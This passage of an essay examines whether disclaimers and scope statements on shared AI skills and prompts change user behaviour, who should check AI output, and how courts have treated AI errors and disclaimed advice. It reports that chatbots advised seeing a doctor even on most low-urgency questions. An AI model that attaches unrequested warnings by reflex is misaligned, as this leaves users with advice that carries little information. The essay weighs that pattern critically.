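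None of the experiments followed people for long enough to observe this. Participants saw the warnings in a single session, often lasting less than half an hour, and many had never seen the wording before, so the effects above are best read as effects on newcomers. Bo and colleagues think disclaimers may suit tools that people use only occasionally, and suggest that warnings might stay effective for longer if they appeared only when errors are especially likely. A scope statement could work that way. For example, a notice that the document is not an NDA would appear only when someone had supplied the wrong document, although something would first have to detect the mismatch.

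### How often models give medical warnings

Chatbots also add their own warnings, whatever the prompt or skill contains. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to each of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 881 (97%) advised seeing a medical professional.

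They graded each answer on a five-step scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer ("I am not a doctor"), and three levels of referral (see a doctor if it gets worse, see a doctor, and see a doctor urgently). Each answer received the grade of its strongest statement, so one with both a disclaimer and a referral counted only as a referral. The 97% therefore does not measure the share of answers with a disclaimer.

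All four models gave stronger referral advice for more urgent questions, which is better than repeating one sentence everywhere, but they rarely left the advice out. A doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. The models gave 308 answers to those questions. Only 27 answers in the whole study lacked a referral, so at least 281 of the 308 (91%) included one, even if only in case symptoms persisted.

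Advising a person to see a doctor is defensible in any single answer. A doctor who cannot examine a patient would often say the same, and missing one serious illness is worse than sending several healthy people to a clinic. But for a person who asks often, "see a doctor" after almost every question carries little information, so they have to judge the urgency from how strongly the advice is worded. The study did not test whether patients notice the difference between "you should make an appointment" and "seek medical attention immediately".

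The figures have other limits. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial. The researchers tested the models in July 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The setting matters more for reusable procedures. Reis and colleagues told the models only to be a helpful assistant, whereas a skill gives detailed directions, perhaps including an answer template with no room for a referral. An agent that follows a template closely, as agents in the software tests described earlier sometimes did, might omit a warning that the same model would otherwise have given, so an adopter would have to test for this.

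### From chatbots to skills

These experiments all showed the warning to the person judging the output, and none of them used a skill, a shared prompt or any other reusable procedure. A disclaimer in a SKILL.md file reaches the user only if the agent repeats it. If the agent doesn't, the disclaimer won't have even the small effect that a warning has on people who read it.

Participants also mostly dealt with a chat reply or a short article, whereas a skill can produce a finished document, with headings and a completed checklist, that a colleague forwards to someone who has never seen the conversation. In the climate study, participants rated the neutral articles well on credibility whatever they had read about AI beforehand. Readers may well respond the same way to a tidy contract report.

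The experiments also provide little evidence about the difference between a disclaimer and a scope statement. In the closest comparisons, health-specific risk cards lowered trust more than general ones, but telling people which way a political chatbot would argue added nothing to the effect of a general warning. Neither specific version gave people a test for whether a particular answer was fit to use.

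Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give small-business owners reports from the NDA skill, some on ordinary American NDAs and some on partnership agreements or foreign contracts. Each report would carry no statement, a general disclaimer, or the line "two-party NDAs under US state law only". They would record who accepted the report, who opened the contract to compare, and who asked for a lawyer. If the scope line works as intended, acceptance should fall for the partnership agreements and stay about the same for the ordinary NDAs. A general disclaimer would more likely lower acceptance of both or neither, unless the owners knew enough about contracts to tell the good reports from the bad.

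## Who is best placed to check the output, and at what cost?

A person can take a warning seriously and still have good reason not to check. Checking takes time or money, most outputs are sound, and a check may miss the one error that matters. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities, which also help determine who should do it.

### When a check pays for itself

A user gains by checking when

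p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, s is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, a contract-review skill produces a wrong report in 5% of uses. Acting on a wrong report costs 2,000, and a check costs 50 and catches 80% of errors. The expected saving from a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 80, which is more than the check costs, so users should check every report.

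The error rate can vary widely between uses, though. Suppose 10% of the uses are out of scope (partnership agreements, say, or foreign contracts), and the skill gets 40% of those wrong but only 1.1% of the others. The overall error rate is still about 5%, but a check is now worth 640 on an out-of-scope report and less than 18 on any other. If a scope statement lets users identify the out-of-scope reports, they can check only those.

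The author could also spend 5,000 on testing that cuts the overall error rate to 2%. A check would then be worth only 32, so sensible users would stop checking.

| Arrangement | Checking, per use | Testing, per use | Remaining losses, per use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Users check everything | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Users check only out-of-scope reports | 5 | 0 | 36 | 41 |
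| Author tests, users stop checking | 0 | 5 | 40 | 45 |

A general disclaimer changes none of the four quantities. It can lower the total only by changing what people do, for instance by prompting users who never checked the output to start checking it, and the experiments on disclaimers show little evidence of that. A scope statement doesn't make the skill more accurate either, but it shows users where checking is most useful.

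The figure of 41 assumes that users recognise every out-of-scope case. If they spot only half and leave the others unchecked, the total goes back up to about 70. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how often the procedure is used. With only 100 uses, the author's 5,000 adds 50 to each, and the total of 90 is worse than having users check everything. Testing becomes better than that after about 167 uses.

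The same arithmetic explains why the small-business owner abroad might ignore the advice to see a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer charges 500 and catches 80% of errors. For a report with a 5% chance of being wrong, the review is worth 80, so the owner is right to skip it. For an out-of-scope report it is worth 640, so the owner should pay for it. The advice is the same in both cases, so the owner can tell them apart only by reading the scope statement.

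An author can also make checks cheaper, perhaps by having the skill quote the clause behind each finding. If that cut the cost of a check from 50 to 20, the total cost per use of checking everything would be 40, slightly less than with the scope statement.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a fuller model in which a reviewer searches for an error and can decide how long to look. Checking pays only when the error rate is above

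κ ÷ (D − R)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes needed to repair it, and D the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. With κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A well-informed reviewer facing a higher error rate checks just long enough to bring the rate of missed errors down to the threshold. A better AI model therefore saves this reviewer time without reducing the errors that get through, until the model is good enough that checking stops altogether. Cheaper checking does reduce them.

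The model also quantifies the effect of misplaced trust. With the same numbers and a true error rate above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking briefs built from company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no people, but it does suggest that a stated error rate, which a disclaimer like "Output may contain errors" lacks, can change how much a reviewer checks.

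### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost, and argued that the law should generally make that party bear the loss. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) ask which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that judgement. The article compares this test with another scholar's reasons for holding hospitals and blood banks liable when patients caught hepatitis from transfusions. Patients can't test the blood they receive, but a blood bank can at least choose its donors.

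Who is best placed to check AI output depends on the type of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. Anyone with a free search tool can catch a citation to a nonexistent case. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for requires reading the case carefully. Probably only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an argument that needlessly gives something away.

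For the partnership agreement, the original legal team was best placed to state the checklist's limits, because they already knew which contracts it covered and could have written them down in a minute. The owner would have needed to learn some contract law to work that out. But only the owner could judge, probably with a local lawyer's help, whether they could afford to take on a partner's debts.

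Studies reviewed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when they know much more about the system than its operators do. That describes the NDA skill well, although the developers in those studies build AI models and usually have far more money than someone sharing a checklist. By contrast, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) puts the main responsibility for open-source AI on whoever adapts it for a specific purpose.

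That second view makes most sense when the adopter is an organisation. A company that installs a skill for 500 employees can test it once on its own contracts, which it knows better than the skill's author does, and spare each employee the same work. The owner abroad didn't write the skill and is the only person using it, so there is nobody to share the work of checking.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that courts lack the information to identify the cheaper avoider, particularly while technology is changing. This is a serious difficulty for a legal rule, but it matters less to an author deciding whether to add a sentence about scope, because the author knows roughly how much effort that takes.

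### The case for leaving the checks to users

Unlike the author, users can see the document and know what a mistake would cost them. In the invented example, a check costs 50. It is worth only 8 to someone with 200 at stake, who should skip it, but 800 to someone with 20,000 at stake, who should pay for it. An author who tested to the most demanding user's standard would waste money on testing that other users don't need.

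Users can save a lot of money even after paying for checks. Someone who would otherwise pay a lawyer 500 to review the contract from scratch pays 70 with the skill, including the check and the remaining losses. The unpaid author gets none of that saving, and might keep the skill private if expected to spend 5,000 on testing or vouch for every result. If users thought the author had guaranteed the result, they might also stop looking for problems that only they could notice.

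*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A procedure author who has never met the users and earns nothing from them may have little of either.

These are good arguments, but they assume that users can do the checking. The value of a check depends on s, the share of errors it catches. If a layperson catches 10% of the errors in a contract report, a check in the example is worth only 10, less than the 50 it costs. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that novices probably need more help and reminders than experts. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), people without lawyers in American courts have some of the same duties as lawyers to review and certify their filings, but none of the training.

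Checks by users also duplicate work. If 1,000 users each pay 50, they spend 50,000, ten times the author's testing budget, and the next 1,000 users have to repeat the checks. Error rates are especially expensive for one user to measure alone. By the formula Lijo uses, showing with 95% confidence that a skill's error rate is below the example's break-even point of 3.125% takes 95 thorough checks in a row with no errors, which would cost 4,750 at 50 each. A person with one contract to sign can't run that test, but an author can run it and publish the result for everyone. The result will hold only for the kind of document tested.

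Users also have little reason to check output for each other. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each organisation that deploys AI bears the full cost of its own verification but receives only a small part of the benefit, so all of them verify too little. Some losses also fall on people who never used the AI, such as patients and litigants (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). A user who weighs only their own loss will check less than those people would want.

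The reply does not require unpaid authors to guarantee anything. The case for user responsibility is strongest when checking depends on facts that only users have, while the reply is strongest on facts that authors already have, such as which documents the skill covers. Writing those down takes little effort, and an author who has done so can reasonably leave the rest to the adopter or user.

### Do the people named as checkers check?

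Naming a reviewer should work best when the reviewer is a lawyer. Lawyers have the training, they sign their filings, and judges can fine them. Looking up whether a case exists is also about as easy as a check can be. Hicks describes a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million.

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

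New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented citations reach court mainly because AI invents fewer, and the figures are poor evidence of whether lawyers check more.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't provide an error rate for lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many lawyers caught the mistake first. It also leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions included at his discretion, and it can't include invented citations that no judge noticed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Still, the 800 cases show that training, a personal duty and the threat of a fine don't guarantee even a check that takes very little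 effort.

Checks that take more work are even easier to skip. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, opponents told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and false accounts of what other cases decided. The lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false accounts in place. Fixing those would have meant reading the cases. According to Brinsa, the lawyer led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The judge fined him $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

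Scientists have a similar problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Each paper had at least one author who could have looked up the references, and many also had editors and reviewers, so making more people responsible for checking does not necessarily mean that anyone checks.

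Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. At that rate, a check in the invented example would be worth between 25 and 33, less than the 50 it costs. The doctors did not do noticeably worse on omissions than on factual errors, which is mildly encouraging for contract reviews, where the danger is often what the report leaves out.

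Human checking has worked much better elsewhere in medicine. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all AI-drafted replies needed editing before clinicians sent them, and the time savings were inconsistent. A clinician who has just seen a patient has a good idea of what the note should contain, but the owner abroad didn't know what a partnership agreement should contain.

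It is uncertain how well these findings carry over to agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or discusses the subject without collecting data. But the cases and experiments above are enough to reject the assumption that an output was really checked because a reviewer is listed.

### Who takes the blame

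Naming a reviewer can still affect who gets blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title phrase for people who take the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the plant's filters. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that the focus on the operators hid the decisions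 of designers, managers and regulators.

The owner abroad fits this description better than the Delaware lawyer, who could have opened the cases. The skill's disclaimer made the owner responsible for a review, but the clean report did not show that the checklist had been written for another kind of contract. A scope statement in the report would have given the owner more control and made their share of the responsibility fairer.

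*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that blame can move towards users even without a disclaimer. In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to harm. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and had them divide the fault again.

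About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When the AI was removed, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed it (73%) moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. This count includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Under a stricter measure that allows for such scaling, the victim or user gained blame in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). One juror had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

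Nguyen and colleagues did not include a skill's author as a separate party or test the effect of a disclaimer. In their cases, the user and the victim were also different people. The owner abroad is both, and could be blamed in either role.

### What happens when people can compare

People choosing between several AI systems can use information about quality to avoid the bad ones, as well as to check a single output. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using a simulated market with 330 participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review themselves, or handed the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

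Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was informative but incomplete, because a third of the lemons had high accuracy scores but were unreliable in use due to poor training data. The labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, participants who saw labels earned 36 more coins per task, out of a possible 300. With six lemons they earned 24 more, and with nine they earned 8 more, a difference that could have been due to chance.

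A smaller group, choosing among nine bad systems and one good one, also saw a data-quality label and could identify the good system with certainty. They earned 91 more coins per task than people with no labels. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was almost certainly better at the tasks than they were.

The high-scoring lemons resemble a skill that does well on its author's own contracts and badly elsewhere. An accuracy figure alone would not reveal that weakness, and the second label served roughly as a scope statement. The comparison is limited because the experimenters guaranteed that every label was true, and participants could not check an answer before accepting it. The result still favours specific information over a general warning, which would have been the same for all ten systems.

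### Does disclaiming make authors less careful?

Disclosure may also affect how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice even more, and the estimators did not discount it enough to compensate. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

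The analogy is limited because the advisers earned money by misleading people, whereas most skill authors gain nothing from a wrong output. An author might still feel that "use at your own risk" makes another afternoon of testing unnecessary, but whether skill authors actually react this way is an open question.

Businesses have a financial reason to take less care. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services that use broad liability waivers while giving what amounts to advice. Many of the providers are small companies that could not pay for the damage if a systematic error reached thousands of users, so they probably don't take the full cost of errors into account. An enforceable waiver further weakens their incentive to prevent errors.

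Disclosure can also make suppliers more careful. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which restaurants improved their hygiene after inspectors' grades became more visible. Disclaimers don't give skill authors the same incentive to test that grades gave restaurants to clean, because careful and careless authors can use the same disclaimer. Published test results for a stated scope would reward careful authors.

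Such a system could have side effects. Public report cards for healthcare providers, which Erlei and colleagues also discuss, changed providers' behaviour but led some to select their patients by risk. Skill authors could similarly protect their results by declaring a very narrow scope. In the invented example, if an author excluded half of all uses, including the 10% that really are unsuitable, users would pay to check many sound reports. The total cost would rise from 41 to about 54 per use, still less than the 70 it costs to check everything.

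## When does a disclaimer protect its author from a damages claim?

A disclaimer best protects its author against someone who read it, lost only money and could realistically have checked the output. It gives the least protection against someone who never saw it or who suffered a physical injury. The outcome also depends on the country, whether the author was in business, and whether judges treat the procedure as advice, a book or a product.

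No court appears to have ruled on a shared skill, prompt or plugin. The closest AI cases are about chatbots and search summaries, and in each the defendant provided the AI system that made the error. A skill's author does not run such a system and usually has no dealings with the user, so older cases about bank references, house surveys, a mushroom guide and flight charts are at least as relevant.

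### What warnings did in the AI cases

Courts in Georgia, Hangzhou and Munich and a tribunal in British Columbia have ruled on false statements by AI systems.

| Where and when | Who sued | What users could see about errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2025 | A radio host whom the output falsely accused | Repeated warnings, some general and some about the request itself | The court dismissed the claim, partly because of the warnings |
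| Hangzhou, 2025–26 | The user | Reminders that output might be inaccurate | The court dismissed the claim, partly because of the reminders |
| British Columbia, 2024 | The user | A link to a page with the correct policy | The airline had to pay |
| Munich, 2026 | Two publishers whom the output falsely linked to scams | Links to sources, but no notice that the text might be unreliable | Google had to stop repeating most of the claims |

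The Georgia case began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. He pasted in sections of the complaint, and the summary was accurate. He then supplied a link instead, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open web pages. After more attempts it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The accusation was an invention, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out the three independent grounds on which OpenAI won:

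1. The output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that a reader could reasonably take as describing actual facts, and the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken this one that way.
2. Walters could not show fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false.
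3. There were no damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

The warnings supported the first two grounds, but OpenAI would have won on the third without them. Riehl was also an unusual reader. He had the complaint and a press release about it, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. The small-business owner in the earlier example had none of these advantages.

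Some of the warnings were also much more specific than a general disclaimer. OpenAI's terms state that output may not always be accurate and, as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), that "[y]ou must evaluate Output for accuracy." But Riehl also learned during the conversation that ChatGPT could not open his link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit was filed. Those replies worked like scope statements because they identified this particular request as outside what the system could do, and the court relied on them. According to Dori, the court also cited expert testimony that Riehl's choice to ignore the replies contributed to the false output.

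AEI welcomes the result because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify. A newspaper that repeated the accusation would be easier to sue than OpenAI. Expecting the user to check the output is reasonable when the user is a journalist, whose job includes verifying, but harder to defend when the user came to the AI because they could not judge the matter themselves.

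Walters argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users would naturally take its output as factual (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). The court disagreed on the facts of this case, but the argument could be stronger if the reader had no reason to doubt the output. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that this kind of lawsuit would be finished if disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims, but cautions that such a weak case can settle little. The media-law blog Inforrm adds that as people come to trust AI more, judges may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user disbelieves it. If people stop taking a disclaimer seriously, it may lose its legal force as well as its practical effect.

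In June 2025, the chatbot in the Hangzhou case gave a user wrong information about a university campus, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan (CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*). The court dismissed the claim, in December 2025 according to Song and Wang and in January 2026 according to Liang, who adds that neither side appealed. It treated the output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm (Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*). Song and Wang report that the company met its duty of care by using common technical measures to improve accuracy and by reminding users of possible errors.

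In both the Georgia and Hangzhou cases, the company had warned users, and there was evidence that it had worked on accuracy. An author who publishes an untested checklist under a disclaimer can offer a court only the warning.

### When a link to the right answer is not enough

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and later asked the airline to refund the difference.

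In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

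The tribunal had no disclaimer wording to assess in this case, because Air Canada also pointed to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never produced the text. The case shows that an accurate statement nearby doesn't make it unreasonable to rely on a wrong one. The same reasoning could count against a skill whose limits are in a reference file while its report reads "no problems found".

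The duty in *Moffatt* came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. An unpaid author has no such relationship with strangers who download a file, but a company that installs the file in its chatbot has one with the customers who use it. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, lawyers at a South African firm, expect the deploying company to be liable in South Africa too, and note that it may also be liable for AI systems used by its outside service providers. They add that *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind South African courts, and that no reported South African case has tested the point.

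The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 is the least favourable to warnings. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described two publishers as known for dubious business practices. The AI had connected them with unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages did. Google argued that sensible users could see that the summary was based on other people's pages and knew to check AI output against the links.

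In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court accepted that users might be able to check, and might even know that they should. But it held that speakers are normally still liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to people who read only a newspaper's front page. Google's overview was a complete answer that contained no hint of unreliability, so users had no particular reason to look further. The judges also saw a tension in Google's position, because the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check every link. The same tension exists in the skills.sh contract skill, which is presented as saving users a manual review.

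Three features of the case limit its reach. First, the publishers won an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, whereas a damages claim usually requires fault. Second, the overview carried no visible warning, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent one would have protected Google, although its reasoning suggests that one would have made little difference. Third, the court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms. A skill author controls neither the model nor the question it is asked, so the AI company or the adopter is the more natural defendant.

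The ruling may not last, because it is preliminary relief and open to appeal, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal in June. PPC Land also describes a September 2025 decision in which a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but found that the one in question was not false.

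The people who sued in Georgia and Munich had never agreed to any terms. Both cases depended on how readers would understand the output. The Georgia court considered a reader who knew what Riehl knew, while the Munich court considered ordinary people searching the web. A disclaimer therefore helps against a claim by a defamed third party only if it changes what readers believe, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it often changes this only slightly.

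Two more cases are pending. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over medical advice that he blames for delaying his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The pastor's case matters more to people who write procedures, because it concerns a user who followed the output and was hurt.

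### When free advice creates a duty

English law has dealt with disclaimed advice since *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges held that someone who gives advice can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract or a fee. But the bank owed no duty because it had disclaimed responsibility.

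This is the strongest precedent for a skill author because the disclaimer prevented the bank's duty from arising, rather than only limiting damages after the bank had done something wrong. However, the agency was a business and received the disclaimer together with the advice. If an agent leaves the disclaimer out of its report, the user receives the advice without it.

*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) limits the rule. A woman bought a modest house after a surveyor working for her mortgage lender reported that it needed no essential repairs. The surveyor had missed that someone had removed the support beneath the chimneys, which later collapsed. The paperwork contained a disclaimer of responsibility and advice to get her own survey. The House of Lords held that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 required such a disclaimer to be reasonable, even though she had no contract with the surveyor, and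 that this one was unreasonable.

To decide what is reasonable, Lord Griffiths asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the claimant could realistically have obtained advice elsewhere given the cost and time, how difficult the task was, and how the ruling would affect each side in practice, including who could insure against the loss. All of these counted against the surveyor. The task was ordinary professional work, the buyer was already paying for it, most buyers in her position relied on the report, and a surveyor can buy insurance more easily than a person buying a cheap house can absorb the loss.

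A company that sells a contract-review plugin to small firms resembles the surveyor in several ways, but an author who is unpaid and probably uninsured does not. The 1977 Act covers only liability that arises in the course of business, so a hobbyist's disclaimer may not have to pass its reasonableness test. For dealings between businesses and consumers, Britain replaced that test with a similar fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

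Scope statements have a separate basis in English law. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in another company after reading its audited accounts, which were wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty of care, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders oversee the company, not to guide investors. Courts consider why the information was given, and a careless adviser is generally not liable to people who use it for another purpose.

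The line "two-party NDAs under US state law only" would be direct evidence of the checklist's purpose. The owner abroad used the checklist for a different purpose, on a partnership agreement, so the author could argue that no duty covered that use. The author wouldn't have to deny responsibility for the checklist's accuracy on American NDAs, and a court would have less reason to find the line unreasonable.

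But in the skill's description, the author told agents to use it for an "NDA or other business agreement". A judge would read the whole file, and that phrase is an invitation to do what the owner did. Following the advice to make descriptions "pushy" could therefore increase an author's legal exposure as well as the range of tasks that trigger the skill. A narrow scope line after a broad invitation may also look like a disguised exclusion clause, and the 1977 Act covers notices that exclude a duty by denying it exists.

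American courts often use a similar rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of the common law. It can make people liable for false information they supply in the course of business or with a financial interest, but only to the limited group they meant to guide. A volunteer who posts a checklist for anyone to use is unlikely to be liable under it, with or without a disclaimer.

### A mushroom guide or a flight chart?

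Liability for advice usually requires carelessness, but product liability often does not. If courts treated a skill as a product, its author could therefore be liable without having been careless. American judges have had to decide whether to treat printed instructions as advice or as a product.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the text's accuracy. The court worried that stricter rules would discourage people from publishing.

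The injured readers also argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning, and the court rejected this too. The publisher would have had to check the book's contents to know which warnings it needed, and the court had just refused to impose that duty. The court also considered it unnecessary to print a notice that the publisher had not checked the text, because publishers don't guarantee their books anyway. A general disclaimer therefore gives such a publisher almost no extra protection, and a specific warning takes real work. The same is roughly true of a website that lists thousands of skills. An author's position is different because the author already knows what the procedure covers. *Winter* did not decide what the encyclopedia's authors owed its readers.

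The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product, so product liability did not apply to the error in this procedure.

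Courts ruled differently on flight charts. The publisher Jeppesen turned official landing procedures into charts for pilots. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a crash near Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side, in two drawings that appeared to use the same scale but did not, and the appeals court treated it as a defective product. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) concerned a crash in Alaska. Jeppesen was liable even though the error was in the government's own procedure, which it had reproduced faithfully. If that rule applied to skills, a company that repackaged somebody else's faulty procedure for sale could not avoid liability by showing that it had copied the text correctly.

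The *Winter* court explained the difference by comparing a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

A skill has features of both. Like the mushroom guide, it is written in ordinary language, and a person could follow it by hand. But normally the agent carries out the steps and the user sees only the result, so the user has no chance to notice an odd step. In the software test described earlier, agents copied a folder path from a template even though the task named another folder. Using a skill this way is much closer to how a pilot uses a chart than to how a reader uses an encyclopedia. Scripts in a skill's folder are software in the ordinary sense.

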